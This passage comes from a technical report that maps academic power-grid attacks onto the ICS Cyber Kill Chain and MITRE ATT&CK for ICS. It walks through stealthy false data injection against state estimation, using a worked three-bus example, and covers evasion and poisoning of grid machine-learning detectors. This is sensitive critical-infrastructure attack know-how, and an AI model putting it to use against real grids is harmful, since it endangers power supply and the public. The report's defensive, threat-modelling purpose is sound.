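# Mapping academic power grid attacks onto the ICS Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&amp;CK for ICS

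## Grid control networks, their machine-learning models and the attacks studied on them

Power companies run an electric grid from control centres, where software combines measurements from substations into a picture of the whole network and operators act on it. The computers, controllers and networks that do this work form an industrial control system (ICS). Since 2009, researchers have published many papers on how an attacker could falsify the picture by altering the measurements. Newer papers study attacks on machine-learning models. Grid companies already use some of these models, but many are still only research proposals.

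Many of these papers describe an attack only from the point where the attacker changes a value. Investigators of real intrusions start much earlier, often with a stolen password or an infected email, and record what follows in two frameworks: the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, from the security training organisation SANS, and ATT&CK for ICS, from the US non-profit MITRE. Describing academic and real attacks in the same terms requires knowing what the academic attacks target and where those targets sit in the network.

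### The path of one measurement

At a substation, instrument transformers scale a transmission line's current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. The signals go to a protective relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) classes the relay as an intelligent electronic device, meaning that it runs its own local program and can act without instructions from the control centre. Either the relay sends its readings directly to a control server, or a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer at the field site, polls the relay and forwards them. The readings may leave the substation by fibre, telephone line, radio or satellite.

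At the control centre, the server stores the reading, a screen shows it to the operator, and a database called the historian archives it. Engineers call this whole arrangement SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). SCADA readings arrive every few seconds, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*, while phasor measurement units, a newer type of sensor, report several times a second or faster.

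The reading then enters the energy management system, the software operators use to run the grid. The state estimator processes it first and feeds its output to nearly everything else, including the program that checks what would happen if a line failed, the one that decides which power plants should run, and the automatic control of generation. A false value that the estimator doesn't reject reaches all of them.

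Practitioners use the Purdue levels to describe where on this path an attacker is. SANS traces the model to Purdue University in the early 1990s, where it was meant to set out good practice for connecting control systems to business networks. Packt's *The Purdue model for industrial control systems* lists the levels from the bottom up: the physical process (0), basic control (1), area supervisory control (2), site operations (3), site business and logistics (4) and the enterprise network (5). These names come from factories. Idaho National Laboratory's *SEI ETF Reference Architecture for Electric Energy OT and Profiles* (2024) has a version for substations, which renames Level 2 the facility level, Level 3 the control centre and Level 4 the business level. Going by those names, the reading starts at Level 0, passes through the relay at Level 1 and the RTU at Level 1 or 2 (diagrams differ),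 and reaches the control server and the estimator at Level 3.

The most important boundary, between Levels 3 and 4, separates the operational network below it, which carries control and measurement traffic, from the office network above it, which is used for email and web browsing. Companies usually place a demilitarized zone between the two, a staging area that neither side fully controls. The preferred arrangement in SANS's *ICS410 Large ICS Site Reference Model* has one side push data into the zone and the other pull it out when needed, so that no office machine has to reach into the control centre. An attacker who has taken over an office computer must therefore still cross one guarded boundary to reach the nearest copy of the reading that operators rely on.

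Sources differ on Level 5: Packt defines it as the corporate network, and Idaho National Laboratory defines it as the internet and the cloud. Nasby (2019) points out that the original model stopped at Level 4 because its designers did not foresee external applications.

### State estimation and the residual test

Raw readings do not yet make a picture of the grid. Meters are noisy, some fail, and most do not measure the quantity from which the rest follows, the voltage angle at each bus. A bus is a node of the network where lines meet, and differences in angle between buses drive power along the lines. State estimation works backwards from the readings to the angles. In the linear version, which engineers call the DC model, the relation is

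z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the unknown state (here, the angles), e the meter noise, and H a matrix that encodes which lines connect which buses and how readily each line carries power. There are more readings than unknowns, and because of the noise no x fits them all. The usual remedy, which Xu, Jaimoukh and Teng (2021), in *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids*, set out in its general form, is weighted least squares: pick the estimate x̂ that makes the squared gaps between z and Hx̂ as small as possible, counting accurate meters for more. With R as the matrix of noise variances,

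x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

The remaining gaps between the meter readings and their estimated values form the residual, r = z − Hx̂. Bad-data detection divides each gap by its meter's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Under ordinary noise, the total follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. Operators set the threshold to tolerate a certain false alarm rate, usually between 1% and 5% according to Xu and colleagues.

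This catches a broken meter well, since a broken meter disagrees with its neighbours. But agreement is all that the test measures. Liu and colleagues drew the consequence in 2009, in the work that Reda, Anwar and Mahmood (2021), in *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, credit with founding the field. Suppose an attacker adds a vector a to the readings and chooses it so that a = Hc for some vector c. Put z + Hc into the formula for x̂ and the new estimate comes out as x̂ + c. The new residual is

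(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

which is the old residual exactly. The estimate has moved by c, the attacker's choice, and the test value has not moved at all. This is a false data injection attack in its stealthy form.

A three-bus grid with invented figures illustrates this. The angle at bus 1 is fixed at zero, and the unknown angles at buses 2 and 3 are x₂ and x₃. Three identical lines join the buses, and each carries 1 MW for every milliradian of angle difference between its ends. Meter A measures the flow from bus 2 to bus 1, which is x₂; meter B measures the flow from bus 3 to bus 1, which is x₃; and meter C measures the flow from bus 2 to bus 3, which is x₂ − x₃. The rows of the measurement matrix H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and without noise A would equal B plus C.

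Suppose each meter has a standard deviation of 1 MW, and meters A, B and C read 51, 20 and 28 MW. A exceeds B plus C by 3 MW. Least squares spreads this mismatch evenly and gives x̂ = (50, 21), with residuals of 1, −1 and −1 and a test value of 3. With one spare reading, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 3.84, so no alarm sounds. If an attacker wants the operator to believe that x₂ is 12 milliradians higher than it is, then c = (12, 0) and Hc = (12, 0, 12).

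| Case | Readings A, B, C (MW) | Estimated flows (MW) | Test value | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51, 20, 28 | 50, 21, 29 | 3 | No |
| 12 MW added to meter A only | 63, 20, 28 | 58, 25, 33 | 75 | Yes |
| Hc added | 63, 20, 40 | 62, 21, 41 | 3 | No |
| Hc added, computed with a wrong value for line C | 63, 20, 37.6 | 61.2, 21.8, 39.4 | 9.72 | Yes |

In the third row, the operator sees 62 MW on a line that carries about 50 MW. In the fourth, the attacker overestimates the reactance of line C (roughly, its resistance to alternating current) by 25%. The attacker therefore adds 9.6 MW to meter C instead of the correct 12 MW, which sets off the alarm.

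Even in this toy example, the attacker needs an accurate matrix H and the ability to change meter readings together, since every stealthy attack on this grid changes at least two of the three. Reda and colleagues doubt that an attacker can easily get the matrix, because the grid's configuration usually exists only inside the energy management system, behind strict access controls, and changes often with maintenance and unplanned failures. Some attacks in the literature need only partial knowledge of the grid. Others infer its structure from published market prices or learn it from a long record of intercepted readings, though the last method requires the attacker to have been reading the traffic for some time.

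The DC model also makes attacks look easier than they are. Reda and colleagues observe that most of the papers they survey use it, while most estimators in industry use the nonlinear AC model, z = h(x) + e. Some of the surveyed studies found that an AC estimator can detect attacks built on the DC model, even fairly small ones. Stealthy attacks on an AC estimator are possible, but they take the form a = h(x + c) − h(x), so the attacker has to know the grid's current state as well as its parameters.

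Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can read every measurement, knows the grid's layout and electrical parameters, knows or can estimate its state, and can replace any reading. They concede that this "may not be easy in practise". The assumption is reasonable because they are designing a defence, and one that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones, but it does not show how likely such an attacker is.

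### Which machine-learning models grids use

Once researchers knew that the residual test misses these attacks, they began training models to detect them. A false-data detector classifies a set or sequence of readings as genuine or tampered with. The readings in the third row of the table are perfectly consistent with one another, but they may be very unusual for that hour and season, which a model trained on past data can detect. One common design, the autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings, then flags any new set that it reconstructs badly.

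There is little evidence that control centres run such detectors. The most useful inventory is *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) from ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas load. It lists a model that learns each source's normal telemetry and flags deviations, but only as a potential use. Other operators may be further along, but ERCOT is large and has an evident interest in the technology.

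Short-term load forecasting was among the first uses of neural networks in power systems. ERCOT now uses machine-learning models to forecast the charge held in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can vary their use. Both tools update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the output of several models, mostly based on decision trees, and add a neural network for some extreme weather. The document that describes these tools mentions wind and solar forecasting only as a possible use across the industry. Its list covers tools that ERCOT developed itself, so it does not show whether forecasts that grid operators buy from vendors use learned models.

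ERCOT also lists a detector of abnormal market prices among its current uses, though it describes the tool as still in development and says staff rely on fixed rules in the meantime. It is building the detector because most pricing anomalies turned out to come from erroneous input data to the dispatch software. Some could go unnoticed for more than six months, even though they were ordinary errors that nobody was trying to hide.

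The attack literature also studies a third kind of model, which assesses grid stability. It predicts whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, or whether losing a single line or generator would push another part past its limits (an N-1 violation). A trained model can do this almost at once, while conventional software has to simulate each case, which is slow. According to *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025), the Danish grid operator Energinet has been working with IBM on such a model, trained on 400 terabytes of simulation data, to warn operators of coming N-1 violations. The model is best described as still in development. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy" and names GridOptions, a tool that proposes plans for relieving overloaded lines,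 as one of the first in use. The human operator keeps full control over which plan to carry out.

The grid models with the clearest record of operational use are forecasters, but much of the research on fooling grid models concerns false-data detectors. A detector reads measurements from inside the operational network. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecaster may also draw on weather feeds, market data and cloud services. Some of these originate outside the operational network, so an attacker could need fewer steps to reach a forecaster's inputs. The effect would be less direct, because the attack would produce bad generation schedules and reserve plans, which operators have some time to correct.

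### Evasion, poisoning and levels of access

An evasion attack alters a trained model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the trained model is faulty. Poisoning a grid model means changing stored records, in the historian or a data archive, before someone next trains on them. That opportunity may recur, because the grid keeps changing and, as ERCOT notes, its models need continuous tuning.

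Evasion methods were borrowed from image recognition and are harder to apply to the grid. The best-known simple method, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every input by a small step in whichever direction most increases the model's error. This works well on photographs because people do not notice slightly altered pixels, but altered grid measurements must also pass the residual test. Zografopoulos and colleagues, an IEEE task force, describe a comparison in which larger steps steadily raised the residual while the success rate against the detector stayed low, so the conventional alarm went off before the evasion became effective. On the three-bus grid, for example, raising meter A alone by another 3 MW from the stealthy readings of 63, 20 and 40 increases the test value from 3 to 12.

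Later attacks keep the falsified measurements consistent with the grid's physics. They start from a stealthy injection and search for an added disturbance such that the detector misclassifies the sum, which must still pass the residual test. In the linear model, the sum leaves the residual unchanged only if it also has the form Hc, so the attacker is in effect searching for a different c that the detector misclassifies. That c may not cause the intended damage, and Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks with higher success rates against detectors generally depart further from the original attack's aim.

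To carry out the search, the attacker needs some access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate the best disturbance directly. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, perhaps its type and the inputs it uses, or has data similar to the training data. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and either submits inputs and observes the outputs, or trains a substitute model in the hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the original. Using a substitute is less reliable against grid detectors, since Zografopoulos and colleagues find that evasive inputs built for one detector work on another only to a limited extent.

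Black-box access to a detector in a control centre requires more than it often does in image recognition, where anyone can upload a picture to a public service. To query the detector, an attacker must already have enough access to feed measurements into the operational network and find out whether an alarm went off. Labels such as "black-box" describe only what the attacker knows about the model, not whether the attacker can read the measurements, rewrite them, or do either undetected. An attacker who can rewrite every meter reading in a region is formidable even without knowing the model's internals.

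In *Threat analysis and adversarial model for Smart Grids*, Sande-Ríos, Canal-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) ask for a fuller statement of where the attacker can get in and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They were prompted by a survey in which Singer and colleagues found that practitioners and academics disagree widely about which grid attacks are realistic. Their criticism applies well to evasion. A typical evasion algorithm needs a current set of measurements, the matrix H, and the detector or a working copy of it. In a real grid, each of these is normally stored on a machine on the operational network, and the attacker has to put the altered readings back into that network before the estimator runs again, within seconds or minutes. The attacker therefore normally needs access to the operational network before the attack can begin.

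## What the two frameworks record

Investigators use two frameworks to describe how an attacker reaches the operational network and the attack that follows. The ICS Cyber Kill Chain, written by SANS, is a sequence of 13 steps that starts with research on the target and ends with the attack on the physical process. MITRE's ATT&CK for ICS is a catalogue of actions attackers have taken against control systems. It is far more detailed but has no set order. Both were written for people who defend networks, and some steps appear in only one of them.

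### Stage 1 of the kill chain

Three analysts at the US defence company Lockheed Martin created the original Cyber Kill Chain in 2011, adapting a military concept to computer intrusions. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) uses it as the model for Stage 1. The paper adds Stage 2 because an attacker who has broken into a control system still has to understand the process, the engineering decisions behind it and its safety systems to cause a predictable physical effect.

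Stage 1 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain resembles an intelligence operation and has five phases. The first, planning, consists of reconnaissance. The attacker studies the target, often from public sources such as company announcements and social media profiles, and may also probe its internet-facing machines. For a control system, the attacker can also research weaknesses in the equipment and in how the process operates.

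The preparation phase has two steps, and an attacker may skip one of them. Weaponization means modifying a harmless file, such as a PDF, for use in the attack. Targeting means choosing whom or what to attack and which tool to use. In Assante and Lee's example, an attacker who obtains a login for the company's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect from outside, doesn't need a modified file.

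The intrusion phase has three steps. Delivery brings the attacker or the infected file to the victim's network, exploit is how the attacker begins to act there, and install or modify gives the attacker a capability to work with. In the VPN example, the VPN is the delivery and the stolen login is the exploit. The attacker may then install malware or use tools already on the machine.

Management and enablement consists of command and control, in which the attacker sets up a channel for sending instructions and receiving data. Capable attackers often set up several channels in case defenders find one. Some protected networks leave only one-way paths, which slows the attacker.

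The last phase, "sustainment, entrenchment, development and execution", has only one step, which Assante and Lee call Act. It includes exploring the network, moving from machine to machine, capturing passwords, copying data out and erasing traces. In an attack on state estimation, the attacker would look during this step for the network diagrams and line parameters that go into the matrix H. The current versions are usually inside the energy management system, but Assante and Lee warn that companies also keep a significant amount of engineering information on office networks, so an attacker might find at least an outdated version there.

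Stage 1 ends once the attacker has compromised the control system's security and can move on to Stage 2. Intent also separates the stages, so if an intruder accidentally crashes a device while scanning the operational network, Assante and Lee count the crash as an unintended effect within Stage 1.

Their example of a campaign that stopped at Stage 1 is Havex, malware that gathered data from thousands of sites over at least three years. Its operators used three delivery methods. Emails with infected attachments mostly affected office networks, and infected websites of equipment vendors mostly affected the demilitarized zone. The operators also planted infected copies of control-system software installers on vendors' websites, and engineers carried these files past the guarded boundary into the operational network. Most reported infections were at the supervisory level, on machines such as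 engineering workstations and operator displays. As of 2015, nobody had documented any Stage 2 activity.

According to Assante and Lee, an attacker can bypass Stage 1 if the defender has control equipment exposed to the internet, or if the attacker has information about the control system and process from a compromised third party, such as a supplier. An academic paper is therefore not unrealistic just because its attacker starts inside the operational network. Exposed equipment gives the attacker access but not the matrix H. A supplier's files may contain the matrix, but the attacker still needs a way in, unless the supplier also has a remote connection to the grid company. Someone also had to break into the supplier first, so part of Stage 1 took place on the supplier's network.

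Access through one exposed RTU is also limited, because it lets the attacker alter the readings of only one substation. This could be enough on the three-bus grid, since meters A and C both measure flows out of bus 2 and may share an RTU. If the company also meters the other ends of those lines, the attacker has to change readings at the neighbouring substations too.

### Stage 2 of the kill chain

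Stage 2 has three phases. In attack development and tuning, the attacker builds a capability for one particular installation. In validation, the attacker tests it on similar or identically configured systems. In the final phase, the ICS attack, the attacker delivers the capability, installs it or modifies what the system already does, and executes the attack.

Defenders can see little of the first two phases, because attackers normally work on stolen data, away from the victim's network. Assante and Lee expect only brazen attackers to experiment on the live system. They add that development and testing can cause a long delay between the two stages. That delay is a problem for an attack on state estimation, because the matrix H may change before the attack is ready. The attacker then has to keep the access open and collect the configuration again.

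Assante and Lee argue that even a simple attack, such as flooding a system with network scans until it stops responding, needs some testing. For a larger attack, the attacker may have to buy the same equipment and software as the victim. Assante and Lee suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases.

Anyone can run a state estimator on an ordinary computer, which makes a false data injection attack look cheaper to test, but the test is reliable only if the attacker's copy of the grid is accurate. The three-bus attacker with the wrong value for line C would trigger no alarm in a simulation that contains the same error, but would trigger one in the real control centre. An academic simulation has the same weakness if it gives the attacker and the operator the same H.

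Assante and Lee use Stuxnet as their example of a campaign that completed both stages. The malware reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. An early version seems to have gathered information and may have been unable to affect the control system. The attackers then built and tested an update, which spread through the plant's network and replaced the older copies it found.

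Much of this account is inference. Assante and Lee write that the attackers may have done reconnaissance on possible routes into the plant, and that delivery was probably by USB stick or an engineer's laptop. They acknowledge that forensic evidence from control systems is usually sparse. Real incidents therefore have undocumented steps too, and a fair comparison with academic papers has to separate what investigators observed from what they inferred.

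One attack may also combine several actions. Some enable it by creating the right conditions, some initiate the change in the process, and some support it while it lasts. Assante and Lee's example of support is false state information that makes operators think everything is normal. In research on false data injection, by contrast, the false information is usually the whole attack, and it causes harm only if an operator or a dispatch program acts on it.

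### Difficulty and effects

According to Assante and Lee, the difficulty of a Stage 2 attack depends on the security of the system, the process, the safety design and the intended impact. A simple denial of service, which disrupts the control system, is at the easy end of their scale. Manipulating the process in a designed way and keeping the option of attacking again are both significantly harder. The scale is based on judgement, not measurements, but the order is plausible. An attacker who only wanted to make the state estimator useless could send it inconsistent readings. Stealthy false data injection is closer to the hard end, because the attacker has to choose a false state that leads to a particular decision and keep the readings consistent with it.

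Assante and Lee name ten effects of attacks and sort them into three categories: loss, denial and manipulation. Six of the effects are loss, denial and manipulation of the operator's view, and the same three for control. Three more are activation, denial and manipulation of safety systems. The tenth is manipulation of sensors and instruments.

The ICS Cyber Kill Chain lists loss, denial and manipulation of both view and control as six separate effects. It does not explain how loss differs from denial, but MITRE ATT&CK for ICS does, in entries with the same names. Denial of view is temporary and ends when the interference stops. Loss of view lasts until someone goes to the equipment and restarts it or operates it by hand. Manipulation of view means that the reported state differs from the real one, and it includes false data injection attacks. If the attacker alters the reading at the instrument,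 the attack is also a manipulation of sensors. A coder therefore needs to know where the reading was altered, which many papers do not specify.

### Tactics, techniques and observed behaviour

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to document how skilled attackers behave on Windows office networks, and released the version for control systems in January 2020. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the four levels ATT&CK uses to describe behavior. A tactic is the attacker's goal in taking an action, and a technique is how the attacker achieves it. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, and a procedure is one attacker's use of a technique or sub-technique.

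The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid illustrates all four. The tactic was Impair Process Control, the technique was Unauthorized Message, and the sub-technique was Command Message. A group known as Sandworm Team carried out the procedure, which was to take over operators' workstations and send unauthorized commands to substation breakers.

MITRE lists 12 tactics for control systems. The example techniques in the table are from v19 of the catalogue, released in April 2026.

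| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Example technique |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Get into the control system environment | Internet Accessible Device |
| Execution | Run code or manipulate functions, parameters and data | Command-Line Interface |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Modify Firmware |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
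| Evasion | Avoid security defences | Masquerading |
| Discovery | Find and identify targets | Remote System Discovery |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment | Insecure Credentials |
| Collection | Gather data and knowledge about the process | Monitor Process State |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | Connection Proxy |
| Inhibit Response Function | Stop safety, protection or operators from responding | Alarm Suppression |
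| Impair Process Control | Manipulate, disable or damage physical control | Modify Parameter |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems, data or surroundings | Manipulation of View |

Evasion here covers any way of avoiding security defences, not just evasion attacks on a trained model. It overlaps somewhat with Inhibit Response Function, but *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that techniques in the latter category may be more intrusive, such as actively preventing the response to a known danger.

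MITRE generally adds a technique to the catalogue because somebody has used it. Its main sources are public threat intelligence and incident reports, along with some published research on new techniques that resemble what attackers commonly do. The ICS entries also reflect what MITRE assumes control equipment can do, according to *In Pursuit of a Gestalt Visualization* (Kapellmann Zafra, Lunden and colleagues, 2020), a joint article by MITRE and the security company Mandiant. Mandiant argued for including feasible techniques that nobody had yet observed, because the public record contained only a small number of well-documented attacks, each of which took a different path.

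The current release of MITRE ATT&CK, v20, contains 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques for control systems but only ten campaigns, or sets of related intrusions, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. In April 2026, MITRE added the December 2025 wiper attack on Polish energy companies, which hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a combined heat and power plant. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : ICS ATT&CK Changelog* shows that the entry cites a report that Poland's computer emergency team published on 30 January 2026, along with analyses by two security companies. An attack that the victim never reports, or that nobody analyses in public, cannot enter the catalogue this way.

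The ATT&CK entry nearest to false data injection is Reporting Message, the sending of false measurements. *Unauthorized Message* (2026) gives only one real example of it, the Maroochy Water Breach, in which the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and a central computer. For Command Message, the sending of unauthorized instructions, MITRE gives eight examples, including the 2015 and 2022 attacks on Ukraine's grid. In the public record, then, attackers have usually sent unauthorized commands, while much of the academic literature studies false measurements.

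The contrast is some evidence of a difference, but may exaggerate its size. An investigator could also code falsified readings under Adversary-in-the-Middle, Manipulate I/O Image or Manipulation of View, so attackers may have falsified readings in more cases than the one listed under Reporting Message.

The entry also leaves out what makes a false data injection attack stealthy, since false readings count as Reporting Message whether they pass or fail the residual test. Researchers have proposed extensions that describe the physical process in more detail.

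### Order and detail

MITRE describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered and notes that an intrusion need not include all of them, because attackers change their goals as they go. It contrasts them with the ordered phases of Lockheed Martin's kill chain. The SANS model also has ordered phases, which help readers find omissions. If a paper describes only the execution of an attack, a reader mapping it to the kill chain can see that delivery and installation are missing. A list of ATT&CK techniques doesn't reveal these gaps, because it can be valid at any length.

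ATT&CK is better for comparing attackers' methods. The kill chain's Act step covers everything from finding a server to copying its files, so two very different intrusions can look identical there. For example, one attacker might intercept readings and infer the matrix H from them, while another copies H from a database. ATT&CK classifies the first as Network Sniffing and the second as Data from Information Repositories.

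Neither framework records how long a step took. An attack can also depart from the kill chain's order by repeating steps or including another kill chain. Stuxnet repeated the exploit and install steps on one machine after another, and the infection of vendors' websites in the Havex campaign had its own kill chain. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers a separate tool, Attack Flow, for connecting evidence from an incident into a sequence.

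### The Enterprise matrix

The ICS catalogue covers only part of an intrusion. MITRE describes attacks on ordinary computers and cloud services in a larger catalogue, ATT&CK for Enterprise, and attacks on AI systems in another, MITRE ATLAS. Each catalogue is a matrix with tactics as columns and techniques listed below them. Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues describe the ICS matrix as starting where the Enterprise matrix ends, and an analyst needs both to follow one attacker through an operational network.

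This is true even deep inside that network. Many machines there, including the workstations that display the process and the servers that exchange data with controllers, run Windows or Linux. Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues call them intermediary systems, because attackers often use them as stepping stones to the control equipment. The ICS matrix covers the control software on these machines but by design leaves out the operating system. An attacker who takes over the whole machine isn't limited to one or the other. In one of their examples, an attacker encrypts the data on an ordinary computer, which is an Enterprise technique, and operators lose their view of the process, which is an ICS technique.

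An analyst cannot easily reduce the Enterprise matrix to a short list, because Mandiant and MITRE found in 2020 that about 96% of its techniques applied to Windows. In *Guarding the Grid*, Garcia Gonzalez and Bergeron (2024) instead built a combined collection for operational networks. They started from 20 types of equipment, took techniques from more than one part of ATT&CK for nine of them, and ended up with 251 techniques and 441 sub-techniques. They used ATT&CK v15, so the figures are not strictly comparable with today's, but their collection has about three times as many techniques as the current ICS matrix.

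For this report, the ICS matrix's largest omission is everything the attacker does before contact with the victim. Reconnaissance and Resource Development, which includes the technique Develop Capabilities, are tactics only in the Enterprise matrix. A mapping that uses only the ICS matrix therefore cannot show that an attacker researched the grid or built a tool, however good the evidence. If an academic paper leaves out these early steps, the mapping will not show the gap, because the matrix has no columns for them.

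The Enterprise matrix also has tactics for stealing credentials and for taking data out of the network. The ICS matrix covers these only in part, with one technique for using a stolen account (Valid Accounts) and another for stealing operational information, which it classes under Impact. The Enterprise matrix may be most needed for mapping attacks on forecasting models, since some of the models' inputs come from outside the operational network.

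### The April 2026 restructuring

MITRE updates ATT&CK about twice a year. The ICS matrix had 81 techniques at its launch in 2020, according to Security Affairs' *MITRE presents ATT&CK for ICS, a knowledge base for ICS*. The later figures are from the release notes, including MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for v18. The matrix changed more in April 2026 than its totals show.

| Version | Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Campaigns |
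|---|---|---|---|---|
| v18 | October 2025 | 83 | None | 7 |
| v19 | April 2026 | 79 | 18 | 8 |
| v20 | October 2026 | 78 | 26 | 10 |

The number of techniques fell from 83 to 79 in v19, although the catalogue became more detailed. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists nine techniques that MITRE revoked and turned into sub-techniques of five new, broader ones, which accounts for the drop. Two of the nine, Spoof Reporting Message and Unauthorized Command Message, became Reporting Message and Command Message, the two sub-techniques of Unauthorized Message. The other nine sub-techniques were new and included three ways of searching a network for devices.

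This can distort a comparison in two ways. The first is a missed match. Suppose somebody coded a paper on false data injection in 2025 and an incident with the same behaviour in 2026. The paper has the old identifier, T0856, and the incident has the new one, T1692.002, so software that compares identifiers would not match them. The security company Glexia notes in its copy of the new entry that this entry replaces the old one, but a table of codes published before the change still lists the old identifier unless somebody updates it.

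The other mistake is to find a match that does not exist. If an analyst records the technique without the sub-technique, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's breakers and an academic paper about false measurements both become Unauthorized Message (T1692). The analyst could then report that real and academic attackers use the same technique, although the real attack sent commands to equipment and the academic one sends false readings to the control centre. Before April 2026, these two kinds of message had separate entries, so this mistake was harder to make.

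Tactics need the same care, because MITRE's *April 2026 ICS Updates* (2026) places both sub-techniques under Evasion as well as Impair Process Control. A reader therefore cannot tell from the identifier whether the attacker wanted to hide something or to disturb the process. In the same release, MITRE split the Enterprise matrix's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but kept a single Evasion tactic in the ICS matrix.

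A mapping should give the ATT&CK version, the full identifier and the tactic for every step. Totals such as "12 of 83 techniques" cannot be compared across versions. As of early December 2026, the current release is v20, which MITRE published on 13 October and followed with a minor update, v20.1.

### From kill-chain steps to tactics

The crosswalk below was made for this report by comparing Assante and Lee's description of each step with MITRE's definitions. Neither SANS nor MITRE has endorsed it. *The MITRE matrix*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, is a partial precedent. It relates PRE-ATT&CK, a separate matrix for early attack behaviour, to the first two phases of Lockheed Martin's kill chain.

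The table lists the tactics for each step, but a tactic alone doesn't always identify the step. Evasion, for example, appears beside four steps, so a coder has to record both the step and the tactic. The second delivery, in Stage 2, may count as Initial Access if the attacker comes back from outside, or as Lateral Movement if the attacker never left. Testing has no tactic in either matrix. The closest is Resource Development, but using it would hide whether the attacker tested the tool or only built it.

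| Kill-chain step | Tactics in the ICS matrix | Further tactics in the Enterprise matrix |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | | |
| Reconnaissance | None | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | None | Resource Development |
| Targeting | None | Reconnaissance |
| Delivery | Initial Access | None |
| Exploit | Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation | None |
| Install or modify | Execution, Persistence, Evasion | None |
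| Command and control | Command and Control | None |
| Act | Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Evasion, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection | Credential Access, Exfiltration |
| **Stage 2** | | |
| Develop | None | Resource Development |
| Test | None | None |
| Deliver | Initial Access, Lateral Movement | None |
| Install or modify | Execution, Persistence, Evasion | None |
| Execute the attack | Evasion, Inhibit Response Function, Impair Process Control, Impact | None |

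## How to code an attack paper stage by stage

To code attack papers, the coder chooses the papers, extracts each one's threat model, lists every capability the attack needs, assigns each capability to a kill-chain step and an ATT&CK technique, and records how well the paper supports it. Listing the capabilities is usually the hard part, because the list has to include steps that the researchers never mention. The procedure is original to this report, and so are the example codings unless the text credits someone else.

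### Choosing the papers

The coder first writes a sampling rule that specifies the databases, search terms, years covered and grounds for excluding a paper. If the search returns too many papers to code, the coder takes a random sample of them. Well-known papers can illustrate the method, but a percentage calculated from them would mostly reflect which papers the coder chose. A written rule also lets others repeat the search and compare the results with other mappings, such as the one by Biebel and colleagues.

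*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a systematic mapping of 118 studies, is a precedent. It found 32 studies that used no simulation. One of them used a robot as a test bed, and the other 31 relied on argument, mathematical proof or numerical examples, so about a quarter of the sample had tested nothing in software or on equipment.

The coder should treat each attack in a paper separately, because the attacks may need different capabilities. For example, one attacker may know the whole matrix H while another knows only part of it.

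### Extracting the threat model

The adversary model by Sande-Ríos and colleagues works well as a checklist because it makes the coder look for things that a short threat model omits.

| Element | What the coder looks for | Categories in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | Where the attacker can get in | Generation, transmission, operation, market, service, customer, and the people in each |
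| Goals | What the attacker wants to achieve | Reconnaissance, service disruption, data theft, market manipulation, a lower electricity bill |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows, and from where | Standards and official documents, contact with equipment in the field, insider knowledge |
| Capabilities | What the attacker can do | Physical or remote access; command injection, false data injection, denial of service and eavesdropping; lateral movement and privilege escalation; persistence and evasion |

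The model also lists motivations, such as fame or financial benefit. A coder can usually skip these, since the motive rarely changes what the attacker has to do.

The source of the attacker's knowledge deserves the most attention. *False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids* (2023), a survey that sorts papers by whether the attacker has full or limited knowledge, found none in which the attacker knew nothing about the system, so a coder should expect at least one knowledge requirement in any paper on false data injection. Sande-Ríos and colleagues classify a practical understanding of a particular grid's topology as insider knowledge, which they think only insiders and attackers with powerful backers can typically obtain. A threat model that gives the attacker the matrix H therefore assumes a lot, unless the researchers show how to infer H from information that is easier to get.

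*Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) offers an alternative checklist of knowledge, resources, access and specificity (whether the attacker wants a particular outcome). It also considers how many times the attacker can fail and still try again, which is worth adding to the list above. On the three-bus grid, the attacker with the wrong value for line C sets off the alarm on the first attempt and may not get a second.

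### Listing and assigning the capabilities

The easiest way to find unstated capabilities is to start from the final effect and keep asking what the attacker must have done just before. Suppose a paper simulates the stealthy attack on the three-bus grid. Its whole threat model is that the attacker knows H and can replace the messages carrying readings A and C.

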